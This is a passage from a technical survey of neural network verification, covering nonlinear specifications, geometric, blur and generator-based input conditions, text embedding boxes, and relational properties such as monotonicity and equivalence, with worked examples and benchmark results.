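| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden neurons | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, one layer, six heads | 3 | 72 | 92 |

On the smaller sine network, splitting with the older rule and always cutting in the middle proved only 9 images. The new way of choosing neurons raised this to 56, and the stored cuts raised it to 60. The gains depend on how tight the initial bounds are. On two handwritten-digit networks, one with sigmoids and one with tanh, GenBaB proved no more images than α,β-CROWN did without splitting. The developers attribute this to very loose initial bounds on the remaining images.

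Splitting nonlinear functions other than ReLU accounts for very little of the vision transformer's jump from 3 to 72, which looks like the best result in the table. The model also contains ReLUs, and splitting those alone proved 70.

These are all ordinary robustness properties, with the nonlinear functions inside the classifier. The 2023 competition version of the ml4acopf benchmark is the test that puts nonlinear functions in the specification. An attack found a counterexample for one of its 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22. α,β-CROWN proved 16 without any splitting, and 18 or 21 when splitting only ReLUs, depending on the rule for choosing neurons. These results are strong evidence that the workaround is practical for equations with squares and sines, although splitting the nonlinear functions themselves proved only one to four more properties than splitting ReLUs alone.

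### Qin and colleagues: relaxing the specification directly

Five years before GenBaB, Qin and colleagues verified nonlinear relations without branching. They wrote a specification as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the network's input and y is its output, and enclosed the possible combinations of x, y and F(x, y) in a convex set. If the largest value of F in that set was below zero, they had proved the specification. Users of the method had to find a suitable set for each kind of formula.

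One of their properties concerned the meaning of labels. An image classifier that mistakes a car for a truck makes a smaller mistake than one that takes it for a frog. Qin and colleagues took distances between the ten labels of an image dataset from WordNet, a database of word meanings: 0 for car and truck, 0.13 for cat and dog, 0.28 for cat and truck. They required the expected distance from the true label to stay below ε = 0.23 when someone disturbs the image. With d_j for the distance to label j, the condition is

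Σ d_j P(j) ≤ ε, where P(j) = exp(y_j) / Σ exp(y_k).

The division disappears if both sides are multiplied by the denominator, which is always positive:

Σ (d_j − ε) exp(y_j) ≤ 0.

Each exponential now depends on a single output, which makes it easy to bound. Over a range from l to u, its graph lies below the straight line between its endpoints and above all of its tangents. Replacing the exponentials with these bounds gives a linear program, which took 3 to 10 seconds per image for a network with 860,000 parameters. For disturbances of up to 6/255, the share of images with a proof was within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which an attack failed. The share that truly meets the specification lies between the two, so the relaxation left very few of those images unproven.

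Products of probabilities were harder to verify. Another property limits the expected error when a program adds several handwritten digits, and its formula multiplies the probabilities from separate images. With disturbances of 2/255, the share of cases where attacks failed exceeded the share proved by 4.2 percentage points for two digits and 26.1 for four.

The energy condition for the pendulum contains squares, so Qin and colleagues introduced a variable X_ij for every product α_iα_j, where the α's are the network's inputs and outputs. They bounded each X_ij with the McCormick inequalities. They also constrained all the products jointly by requiring the matrix with entries X_ij − α_iα_j to be positive semidefinite. This means that for any weights w, the sum of w_i w_j (X_ij − α_iα_j) over all i and j is at least 0.

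A small example shows what the extra constraint can do. Let a and b lie between −1 and 1, and consider 2ab − a² − b². It equals −(a − b)², so it is never positive. The McCormick inequalities, however, allow the variable for ab to be 1 when a = b = 0, while the variables for a² and b² are 0. That gives an upper bound of 2. With weights 1 and −1, the semidefinite constraint says that the variables for a², b² and ab satisfy

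X_aa − 2X_ab + X_bb ≥ (a − b)² ≥ 0,

which is the claim itself.

The constraint helped only modestly on the pendulum, letting Qin and colleagues prove the energy condition for 0.9% more test points at small disturbances and 4.8% more at larger ones. They concluded that the input regions were small enough for simple bounds to work almost as well. Another possible reason is that the energy formula contains squares but no products of two different quantities, so there is little interaction between quantities for the constraint to capture.

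They also compared the relaxation with a search over 239,000 grid points, which was possible because the pendulum has only three state variables. With a disturbance of 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of the test points, and the relaxation proved that there was none for 70.00%. At 0.06, the gap was 22 percentage points. The grid search can miss violations between grid points, so its percentages are upper limits. The relaxation was about ten times faster.

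Perhaps the most useful result came from comparing two pendulum networks. Qin and colleagues trained one only to predict the next state, and the other with an added penalty for breaking the energy rules. The plain network had the lower one-step test error, 0.054 against 0.072, but at a disturbance of 0.06 they could prove the energy condition for 34.53% of test points on the plain network and 64.16% on the other. Over 200 steps, the pendulum predicted by the network with the penalty followed the true motion closely and came to rest, as a damped pendulum should, while the one predicted by the plain network kept swinging.

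Later tools handle larger networks than Qin and colleagues' method and are easier to use. The semidefinite solver was slow enough that Qin and colleagues used a pendulum network with 120 parameters, whereas the smallest ml4acopf networks have about 4,000. A bound propagation library builds its bounds from the operators in the network file, so users don't have to derive a convex set by hand for each new formula. When a single relaxation is too loose, Qin and colleagues' method cannot tighten it further, but later tools can recover some of the loss by splitting, as they did for six of the ml4acopf properties.

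### Solvers that are right up to δ, and straight-line approximations

An exact decision procedure for formulas with sines over all real numbers is impossible in general. The solver dReal therefore settles for a slightly weaker promise, known as delta-completeness. The user chooses a small number δ, and on a bounded region dReal always returns one of two answers:

- "unsat", which means that no counterexample exists
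- "δ-sat", which means that a solution exists if every constraint is loosened by δ

To check the claim x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3, dReal searches for an x where x(1 − x) > 0.3. With δ = 0.01, even the loosened query, x(1 − x) > 0.29, has no solution, so dReal must return "unsat". With δ = 0.1, the loosened limit is 0.2, which x(1 − x) exceeds at x = 0.5, so dReal may return "δ-sat" although the claim is true. For the claim x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25, dReal may return "δ-sat" however small δ is.

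A δ-sat answer may not come with a real counterexample, so the user has to run the network to check. Unlike a semidefinite relaxation, dReal accepts sines and exponentials directly and can keep refining until the remaining uncertainty is at most δ. A semidefinite relaxation gives one bound, and if that bound is too weak, the user can't tell whether the property holds. However, dReal's search splits the region into ever smaller boxes. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, so dReal suits small networks and low-dimensional inputs.

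Another option is to bound each curve above and below with straight segments. *OVERT* (2021) does this for the motion of controlled systems and solves the result by mixed-integer programming. One example is a cruise-control model with six state variables, in which friction grows with the square of each car's speed. More segments give a closer fit but require more binary variables. In these experiments, the extra variables affected the solver less than those encoding the network's ReLUs.

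*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses OVERT's approximations to turn polynomial conditions into linear ones that existing verifiers can check, and adds SMT reasoning to make up for the approximation. It also analyzes a cruise-control problem, with relative positions from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The networks had two or four layers of 64 ReLUs, and each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. A closer approximation excludes more false alarms but produces more queries, so it made some runs faster and others slower, and no setting was best for every network.

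### Nonlinear conditions in the query file

A polynomial relation can also stay in the query file, since VNN-LIB 2.0 allows multiplication. With d as `X[0]`, v as `X[1]` and the acceleration as `Y[0]`, a violation of the braking condition from the start of this section takes one line:

```
(assert (> (* X[1] X[1]) (* -2.0 Y[0] X[0])))
```

Sources disagree about how new this is. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements over version 1.0, while Roy and colleagues say that both versions offer the same arithmetic. Either way, the verifier now has to convert the formula in the line above into something it can bound, which the benchmark's author used to do, so its work is no easier.

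VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark of this type called "adaptive cruise control non linear". It has one network, 50 properties and a total time limit of 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description from its proposers, so their report doesn't state the exact condition it tests. The benchmark's name and the fact that its files exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0 suggest that the nonlinear condition is in the query, not in the network.

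The cruise-control benchmark had no 1.0 version, so it tested the tools' parsers as well as their bounds. On most other benchmarks, a tool that could not parse a construct in the 2.0 file could use the 1.0 version instead. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, however many properties it solves. α,β-CROWN earned the full 600 points across the six benchmarks of the extended track, so no tool solved more of the cruise-control properties, but it did not necessarily decide all 50.

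## Can rotations, blur, weather or rewording be specified?

Adding layers after the network lets a verifier check a nonlinear relation, but for rotation, blur or rewording, the hard part is specifying the input condition. When a camera tilts by one degree, almost every pixel of its image changes, but the angle alone determines all the changes. A box lets each pixel vary independently, so it doesn't capture this dependence on the angle.

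### A two-pixel example

Suppose a camera has two pixels, side by side, and a bright spot one pixel wide moves past it. At t = 0 the spot fills pixel 1, at t = 1 it fills pixel 2, and at t = 2 it has left the picture. In between, a pixel's brightness is the share of it that the spot covers:

p1 = max(0, 1 − t), p2 = 1 − |t − 1|.

The possible images (p1, p2) form a bent line that runs straight from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then straight to (0, 0). This line is non-convex and has no area. Each pixel takes every value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box around the line is the whole unit square. That box contains (1, 1), an image with two spots, which a single moving spot never produces.

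Suppose a network adds the two brightnesses, and the claim is that its output never exceeds 1.2. The claim is true on the bent line, where p1 + p2 is at most 1. But the box also contains (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Splitting neurons doesn't help, because that point violates the claim.

Real images have the same problem in many more dimensions. Rotating a 28 × 28 image through a range of angles produces a curve in a space with 784 dimensions, and the box around that curve can have up to 2^784 corners. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, describe how to compute one pixel of the changed image:

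1. Find the point of the original image that moves to this pixel.
2. That point usually lies between four pixels, so average their values, giving more weight to the nearer ones.
3. Apply any change in contrast and brightness.

As the angle grows, the point in step 1 moves along an arc. Whenever it crosses into a new group of four pixels, the brightness graph can have a kink. This makes the set of rotated images curved as well as thin.

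### Enclosing the changed images

Early methods used the box, but in 2019 Balunović and colleagues replaced it with linear bounds in a method called DeepG. DeepG bounds each pixel's brightness with two linear functions of the transformation's parameters, one above and one below. The bounds for all pixels share the same parameters, so they preserve some of the relationship between pixels.

In the example, the best upper line for p1 is 1 − t/2. For p2, the flat line p2 ≤ 1 touches the peak at t = 1 and leaves as little excess area as any other valid upper line. But at t = 0 these two bounds still allow the image (1, 1), so the verifier again gets a maximum of 2. The tilted line p2 ≤ (1 + t)/2 would have given 1.5, but DeepG chooses its lines without using any information about what the network does with the pixels.

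Batten and colleagues use several linear bounds per pixel. Together, p2 ≤ t and p2 ≤ 2 − t match the graph of p2 exactly. They exclude (1, 1), which lowers the maximum to 1.5. More lines can't improve the upper bound on p1, whose graph bends the other way, because the region below several lines is always convex. Getting the maximum below 1.2 requires splitting the parameter range at t = 1. Both graphs are straight on either side of the split, so the bounds are exact and the maximum is 1.

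To find lines that are valid for every angle without checking each angle, Batten and colleagues sample transformations at random and use linear programs to fit lines that hold at every sample. They then use branch and bound, with a limit on how quickly the brightness can change, to work out how far the true brightness could cross a line between samples. Moving the line by that distance makes it valid for every angle. On networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, the extra lines let them decide up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

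The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP still uses plain boxes to specify camera movement. According to Ladner and colleagues, its images come from dense three-dimensional maps of rooms, which let a program compute the view from any camera position. The input condition gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The classifier, which has four or six convolutional layers and 20 possible labels, must keep the same label.

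The movements are tiny. The examples given are 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees. With ranges of that size on either side of the starting position, it would take 500 boxes to cover one centimetre of movement, 2,000 to cover one degree of rotation, and a million to cover every combination of the two. Part of the difficulty is that objects hide each other. When a nearer object starts to cover a pixel, the pixel's colour jumps, so its interval has to span both colours however little the camera has moved.

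### Putting the change in front of the network

Another approach is to build the transformation into the network as extra layers at the front. The input is then the angle or the strength of the blur, and the input condition is an ordinary box with a few dimensions. In the example, t becomes the only input, and the new layers compute

p1 = ReLU(1 − t), p2 = 1 − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(1 − t).

When the network adds the two pixels, the ReLU(1 − t) terms cancel, leaving 1 − ReLU(t − 1), which is at most 1. The verifier proves the claim without a split because it tracks both pixels' dependence on the same neuron.

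How well this works in practice depends largely on whether the change is linear in its parameters once the image is fixed.

| Change | Parameters | Effect on a fixed image |
|---|---|---|
| Haze | share of fog colour mixed in | linear |
| Contrast and brightness | a factor and an offset | linear |
| Mixing in a blurred copy | share of the copy | linear |
| Change of frequencies | strength of each wave pattern | linear |
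| Rotation, zoom, shear | angle or factor | nonlinear |
| Changing the width of a blur | width | nonlinear |
| Camera movement | position and direction | nonlinear, with jumps |

A simple model of haze mixes each pixel x_k with a fog colour c. If h is the share of fog, the new value is

(1 − h)x_k + hc = x_k + h(c − x_k).

For a given image, x_k and c are constants, so a single linear layer with input h produces every hazy version exactly. These versions form a straight segment in pixel space, which the verifier can describe without approximation. *DeepCert* (2021) covered haze and blur. Its test-based mode checks only one modified image at each chosen strength, so the strengths in between go unchecked.

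*Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) covers the fourth row of the table. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and changing the strength of one pattern alters many pixels together. Converting the patterns back into pixels is a linear operation, so one layer is again enough. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses the term "structural robustness" for resistance to such coordinated changes.

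Rotation is harder to build in because the averaging step multiplies horizontal distances by vertical ones, and the four pixels to average change with the angle. Batten and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to split geometric transformations into layers gave looser bounds in standard verifiers than treating each transformation as a whole. The two-pixel example is unusually favourable in this respect.

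### Two ways to describe a blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the small grid of weights is the kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make the kernels for camera shake, box blur and sharpening depend linearly on a strength. For a blur kernel K the idea is

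(1 − z) × (the kernel that changes nothing) + z × K.

A single input, z, covers the whole range of blur, from none at z = 0 to full strength at z = 1. The weights always add up to 1, so the image's overall brightness doesn't change.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, object that such mixtures miss the blurs at intermediate angles. An equal mixture of a horizontal and a diagonal motion blur is an overlay of the two, not a motion blur at an angle in between. Their tool, VeriDou, therefore gives each weight in the kernel its own range. To cover all motion blurs from 0° to 45° with a 5 × 5 kernel, they let only the eleven weights that the blur line can touch vary, each between 0 and 1/5. VeriDou can also add noise to each pixel separately, and it encodes both the blur and the noise in one linear layer.

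The experiments covered five image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters, on 14,340 problems with 30 seconds each. Pixel noise alone, of up to 0.04 in either direction, led to counterexamples in 0 to 20% of cases, depending on the network. Mixtures of fixed kernels raised this to as much as 53%. Free kernels combined with noise led to counterexamples in 65 to 99% of cases.

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks which look robust under narrower tests do not generalise to a wider range of distortions. That is probably true, but the figures overstate the problem. Enlarging a set of inputs can only add counterexamples, and this set includes changes that aren't blurs. A real blur's weights add up to 1, but this set allows eleven weights of 1/5, which add up to 2.2 and more than double the image's brightness. The pixel box has the same problem on a larger scale, because giving each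 value its own interval lets it vary independently of the others. However, the comparison counts only counterexamples that are close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity, which should remove the worst of these unrealistic changes.

The noise also increases the number of inputs. With a 5 × 5 kernel and no noise, the extended network has at most 25 inputs. Noise adds one input per pixel, which can mean thousands, so the specification no longer has the low input dimension that made extra layers attractive.

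### A wildfire detector

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, tried both an exact layer and a learned one on the same system, Elbit Systems' infrared wildfire detector for aircraft. The network they verified takes two frames of 25 × 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and the current one. It has 92,481 parameters and outputs a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. They created the test images by adding simulated fires to real flight recordings.

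Their first property concerns a fire that gets stronger. The current frame is b + sq, where b is the background, q is the fire pattern and s is the intensity. This is linear in s, so one layer with a single input describes it exactly. The property requires that for every s from 1 to 2, the score is at least as high as it was at s = 1. α,β-CROWN decided all 2,011 queries, taking just under four minutes on average. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds and found counterexamples for the other 877 (44%), where some stronger fire got a lower score than the original one. A lower score may still be above the alarm threshold, so these are not necessarily missed fires.

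The second property concerns blur in the sensor. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread depends on where in the pixel the fire lies and on a blur parameter that varies between sensors. The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that models this spread, but it comes from a simulation and contains operations that verifiers don't support. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate the function. This network takes the two coordinates, the blur parameter and the intensity as inputs and outputs the patch. A fixed layer then adds the patch to the background. The score must stay at or above the alarm threshold for all values of the four inputs within their ranges.

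| Outcome | Stronger fire, exact layer | Blurred fire, learned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Time ran out | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |

Each blur query had a graphics processor and four hours. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average, and proofs took more than two hours. The paper gives an average of 2,188 seconds over all the blur queries, but that figure is only reproducible if the queries that ran out of time count as zero seconds. Counting them at the full four hours gives about 11,100 seconds, or three hours. (The description of the set-up mentions 1,698 blur queries, but the outcomes add up to 2,011.)

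A specification with four inputs can therefore still be hard to verify. The verifier has to bound a nonlinear generator as well as the detector, and any looseness in the generator's bounds carries over to the detector's. Refaeli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters and the structure of the property, though the two tests also use different hardware and set different requirements for the score.

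### Learning the change from examples

The wildfire team had a function to imitate, but no such function exists for snow on a road or different light on a runway. There may be plenty of pictures, though, and a generative network can learn from them to turn a few numbers into an image. Some of these numbers have a fixed meaning, such as distance. The others, called latent variables, account for the remaining variation and get their meaning during training.

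Three competition benchmarks take this approach. The taxiing controller in LinearizeNN gets its images from a generator that Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). Two of the generator's four inputs are latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings.

The cGAN benchmark concerns images of a vehicle ahead of a car. It is named after conditional generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that fit a given condition while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four latent variables as inputs. The discriminator scores how real the resulting image looks and estimates the distance. The property requires that when the distance given to the generator stays in a small range,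 the discriminator's estimate stays in a slightly larger range with the same centre. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

A proof of this property shows that the two networks agree, but they could share an error because they were trained together. If both treated a vehicle at 20 metres as one at 25, the property could still hold. The query also does not use the realism score, so the verifier may search images that the discriminator would reject. The specification could require a minimum score, but the proof would then rely on the discriminator to identify realistic images correctly.

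The distribution-shift benchmark, from the developers of Marabou, tests a classifier for handwritten digits. Its generator takes an original digit and a latent description of a shear, which slants the digit, and outputs the sheared digit. Another network estimates the average shear for the given image, and the property covers a ball around that average in latent space. Of the 792 inputs, 784 are the original's pixels, which the query fixes, and the other eight describe the shear.

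A shear has an exact formula, so this benchmark doesn't strictly need a learned generator. The formula makes the benchmark a useful test of the method, because anyone can compare the generator's slanted digits with exactly sheared ones. Snow and dusk have no such formula, so the generator's versions can only be compared with more photographs.

### Does a proof about a generator apply to the world?

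The main objection to learned generators is that the proof covers only the images they produce, which may differ from real ones. If the training pictures of a runway contain no wet tarmac, the generator will probably never produce any, and a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway doesn't apply when it rains. Some settings of the latent variables may also produce images that no camera would take, and a counterexample among these may not matter.

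Counterexamples are the easier results to check when there is a trusted simulation. In the wildfire system, a counterexample is four numbers. An engineer can feed them to the manufacturer's original function, add the resulting patch to the background and run the detector. If the score is still too low, the failure is real, provided the simulation is accurate.

Proofs need a guarantee that the generator is accurate everywhere in the region. Refaeli and colleagues checked theirs on training and separate validation data, found errors below the sensor's noise level, and regard the remaining error as negligible. This is good evidence, but samples can miss the worst case, and the detector might react strongly to a small error in the patch. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the generator itself in future work.

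If someone can establish a limit δ on the generator's error, a standard way to close this gap is to add 25 inputs, one for each pixel of the patch, each ranging from −δ to δ. The true patch then always lies within the set that the verifier searches, so a proof also holds for the manufacturer's function. This raises the number of inputs from four to 29, and most of the queries already timed out with four.

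Without a reference function, one can only estimate what share of real images a generator covers. One way is to take real photographs not used in its training and search for the input that reproduces each one most closely. The share of photographs with a close enough match estimates the generator's coverage. If 300 random photographs all have a match, then with 95% confidence the generator covers at least 99% of the images from that source, because with lower coverage at least one of the 300 would probably have failed. This result doesn't extend to a different airport or season. Because the matches are only approximate, the proof also has to include a margin around every generated image, and if every pixel can vary within a margin, the verifier again has to handle thousands of inputs.

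Defenders of generators can fairly reply that every specification is a model of the world. An L-infinity ball around a photograph contains no rotated or rainy version of it unless the change is extremely slight, and most of its members are the photograph with static that no camera would add. A generator that covers most real runway images gives a more relevant guarantee than such a ball does. But its omissions are hidden in its weights, whereas anyone can see from a ball's definition what the ball leaves out.

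### Rewording a sentence

An image can change gradually, as when a pixel gets slightly brighter, but a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" can change only in discrete steps. Neural network verifiers search continuous regions, so a specification for text needs some way to turn a set of sentences into such a region.

The safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn a sentence's rewordings into points in 30-dimensional space, called embeddings, and draws a box around them. One of its two datasets concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that recent European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other concerns medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice. According to Ladner and colleagues' report, earlier work mostly used film reviews, which have no clear connection with safety.

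For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, the benchmark uses variants with the same meaning, made by altering letters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite whole sentences. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converts the variants into embeddings, and the classifier must give the same label to every point in the box formed from them. The classifier is small, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and each of the 1,080 instances has a 20-second time limit.

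Most points in such a box do not correspond to any sentence, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of a given length. Even a box around two variants has 2^30 corners, about a billion, if the two embeddings differ in every coordinate. Two of those corners are the variants themselves, and each of the others takes some coordinates from one variant and the rest from the other, like the two-spot image in the first example.

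A proof over the box covers all the variants used to build it, along with any other sentence whose embedding falls inside. If one of those sentences has a different meaning, the specification requires the wrong label for it. Variants that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't cover them. The embedding gap also makes counterexamples harder to interpret than they are for images. Any list of pixel values can be displayed and judged by eye, but an embedding has no straightforward translation back into words, so it may be impossible to tell whether a user could ever trigger the failure.

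Replacing the box with the convex hull of the variants' embeddings can shrink the region. A linear layer in front of the classifier takes weights as inputs and computes the weighted average of the embeddings. The weights must be at least 0 and add up to 1. For two variants, the hull is the segment between their embeddings, which excludes the box's other corners, but the points between the two embeddings still don't correspond to sentences.

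A box is useful only if it also contains rewordings that nobody thought of, since one could check the generated variants without a verifier by running the classifier on each. How often it contains such rewordings depends on Sentence-BERT, which the proof does not cover.

### Word substitutions

A word-substitution specification lists the permitted replacements for each word in a sentence and requires the label to stay the same for every combination. Using a finite list avoids points that don't correspond to any words. With ten words and five choices for each, there are about 9.8 million sentences, which a computer can check one by one if the network is small. With twenty words there are about 95 trillion, too many to check individually.

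A verifier can instead enclose the word vectors available at each position in a box and bound the network's output over all the positions together. The twenty-word sentence needs twenty boxes, and a proof covers all 95 trillion combinations. The boxes again contain points that match no word, so a counterexample may lie between "film" and "movie". To exclude these points, the author can add a binary variable for each word choice and require exactly one choice per position. The same sentence then needs 100 binary variables, and every counterexample is a sentence that someone could type.

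Both versions require the verifier to analyse the whole network that reads the words. In safeNLP, the language model runs before verification begins, and the verifier analyses only the small classifier that follows it. Word substitutions are also limited to the replacements on the list, so they cannot express a change of word order or a complete rewrite. A replacement that is harmless in one sentence can change the meaning of another. For example, "fine" can replace "good" in "a good day" but not in "a good deal of pain".

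## Can properties that compare several runs be checked?

We can check a network's label for a rotated or reworded input by itself, against the required label. Other properties require comparing two or more runs, and researchers call these relational. For example, suppose a bank's network gives a credit score of 0.7 to an applicant who earns 40,000 and 0.6 to an otherwise identical applicant who earns 45,000. Either score may be fine by itself, but comparing them shows that the network penalises a higher income.

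Four relational properties come up most often. In the table, f is the network, x and x′ are two inputs, and each property must hold for every linked pair in the domain.

| Property | Link between the inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in input i | x_i ≤ x′_i, all other inputs equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Global robustness | ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε | f(x) and f(x′) give the same label |
| Individual fairness | x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex | f(x) and f(x′) give the same decision |
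| Equivalence of f with a retrained or quantised version g | x = x′ | f(x) and g(x′) differ by at most δ |

A single run cannot show that a network violates monotonicity, robustness or fairness, because some constant function gives the same output at that input and has all three properties. A counterexample therefore needs two inputs. A counterexample to equivalence needs only one input, but both networks must be run on it. In either case, anyone can check the counterexample with two runs.

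Fixing one of the two inputs turns a relational property into an ordinary one. Local robustness is global robustness with x fixed to a particular image, whose label the user can compute in advance. A competition benchmark from the aerospace company Collins does the same for monotonicity. Its networks predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and Ladner and colleagues report that its monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. The prediction at that point is known, so the verifier only has to bound one run, but the proof covers only inputs near that point.

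### Two copies in one network

The usual way to check a relational property in full is to combine two copies of the network into one larger product network, which maps the pair (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). The link between the inputs becomes an ordinary input condition, and the negated requirement becomes an ordinary output condition. For monotonicity, a counterexample satisfies x_i ≤ x′_i and f(x) > f(x′). The construction is exact, so a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints can also decide the new query.

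Checking two runs together requires a larger search. Two ACAS Xu networks together have 600 ReLUs, which raises the worst case from 2^300 sub-problems to 2^600. Monotonicity adds only one unknown input, because the two runs share all the others, but global robustness doubles the number of inputs. Relational properties also tend to cover the whole domain instead of a small ball around one point, and more neurons are unstable over a larger region.

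A more avoidable loss of precision occurs when the verifier doesn't track how the two copies are connected. Take f(x) = 2x for x between 0 and 1, and the claim that f(x′) − f(x) ≥ 0 whenever x′ ≥ x. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, it finds both outputs lie between 0 and 2. These bounds allow f(x′) to be 0 while f(x) is 2, so the verifier can't rule out a difference as low as −2.

Splitting the inputs does not solve this. If x and x′ lie in the same piece of width w, separate bounds allow a difference of −2w, which is negative however small w is. As with y ≤ x1 in the first section, the property holds with no margin. Monotonicity always has this problem when x′ may equal x, because the two outputs are then equal.

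Linear bound propagation can subtract the outputs before it computes numeric bounds, which gives 2x′ − 2x. But over the box where both inputs range from 0 to 1, the minimum is still −2, at x = 1 and x′ = 0. The specification excludes that pair by requiring x′ ≥ x, which cuts the box down to a triangle. The verifier has to use this constraint to get the correct minimum of 0.

Choosing different inputs can also remove the slanted face. Let the unknowns be x and the increase d = x′ − x, and let an extra linear layer compute x′ = x + d. The difference is then 2d, which is at least 0 on any box where d is at least 0. However, if x and d each range from 0 to 1, x′ can be as high as 2. This does no harm here, but another network might violate the property only for inputs above 1, which would cause a false alarm.

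### Bounding the difference itself

Even with the inputs linked, the ReLU relaxation can break the connection. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, again with x′ = x + d. To bound f(x′) − f(x) from below, the verifier needs a lower line for the second copy, αx′, and an upper line for the first, (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

f(x′) − f(x) ≥ α(x + d) − (x + 1)/2.

The best slope is α = 0.5, which gives the bound d/2 − 1/2. At d = 0, the two copies receive the same input and must return the same output, but the bound is still −0.5. The verifier has to split the ReLUs to recover this equality, which is obvious from looking at the copies together.

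Difference tracking avoids this by computing bounds on the change between the two runs at every layer. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, and its inputs in the two runs are y and y′, then

(Wy′ + b) − (Wy + b) = W(y′ − y),

so the offsets cancel. A ReLU never reverses a change and never enlarges it. If its input rises by d, its output rises by somewhere between 0 and d. In the example, this immediately gives f(x′) − f(x) ≥ 0, without a split.

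The same idea works for two networks with the same structure but different weights, W and W′. Leaving out the offsets, the difference after a layer is

W′y′ − Wy = W′(y′ − y) + (W′ − W)y.

One term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other adds the effect of the changed weights. Suppose quantisation rounds a weight from 0.3141 to 0.31, and the layer's input is the same in both networks and lies between 0 and 10. Bounding each network's output separately gives ranges of 0 to 3.141 and 0 to 3.1, so the outputs might differ by more than 3. Tracking the difference shows that they differ by at most 0.0041 × 10 = 0.041. Paulsen, Wang and Wang used this approach in *ReluDiff* (2020), a tool for comparing networks of this kind.

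Difference bounds are not always enough. The function

f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

has slope 0 below 0, slope 2 from 0 to 0.5, and slope 1 above that, so it never decreases. If x rises by d, each ReLU rises by between 0 and d. A verifier that treats these changes as independent gets a lower bound of 2 × 0 − d = −d and cannot prove monotonicity. It has missed that the second neuron can only be active when the first is. Splitting the range of each input at 0 and 0.5 fixes the problem. Only six combinations of pieces contain a pair with x ≤ x′ that the verifier has to consider, apart from shared endpoints, and f is linear in both runs on each of them.

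In 2024 Banerjee, Xu and Singh refined difference tracking in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, RaVeN, uses linear bounds instead of an interval to describe the difference between runs at each neuron, with rules for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It passes these bounds and the usual bounds on each run to a linear program, which can prove a property by combining facts about several runs that would not prove it separately.

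Zonotopes offer another way to keep the connection, because two runs can share the same factors. Let x = 0.25 + 0.25a and d = 0.25 + 0.25b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. For f(x) = 2x the outputs are

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5a and f(x′) = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

Subtracting them removes a and leaves 0.5 + 0.5b, which is never negative. PyRAT's developers say that "relational zonotopic domains" let the tool handle the new relations between inputs and networks in VNN-LIB 2.0.

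VNN-LIB 2.0 lets solvers reuse bounds between equal or isomorphic networks. Roy and colleagues expect this to make solvers drastically more efficient, but it doesn't tighten the bounds, which these methods do by tracking differences. For f(x) = 2x, a solver that reused bounds would have the interval from 0 to 2 for both runs, so its bounds would still allow a difference of −2.

A verifier can sometimes check equivalence after quantisation without analysing a second network. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV3, the 2026 version of NNV, also handles disturbances of the weights. Rounding to two decimals moves each weight by at most 0.005, so the quantised network belongs to the set of networks whose weights each differ from the original by at most that much. If the verifier proves that no network in this set changes an image's label, then the quantised network doesn't change it either.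 The proof may fail even when the quantised network keeps the label, because the set also contains the worst combination of rounding errors over thousands of weights.

### One disturbance for many images

Some relational properties involve more than two runs. For example, an attacker who sticks a transparent film on a camera adds the same pattern to every picture. Such a pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation if it makes the network misclassify many images. Each image may have some pattern that causes the network to misclassify it, even if no single pattern works on all of them.

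Suppose the pattern has one strength, δ, between −1 and 1, and a verifier has found lower bounds on how far the correct label leads in two images:

- lead in image 1 ≥ 0.5 + δ
- lead in image 2 ≥ 0.5 − δ
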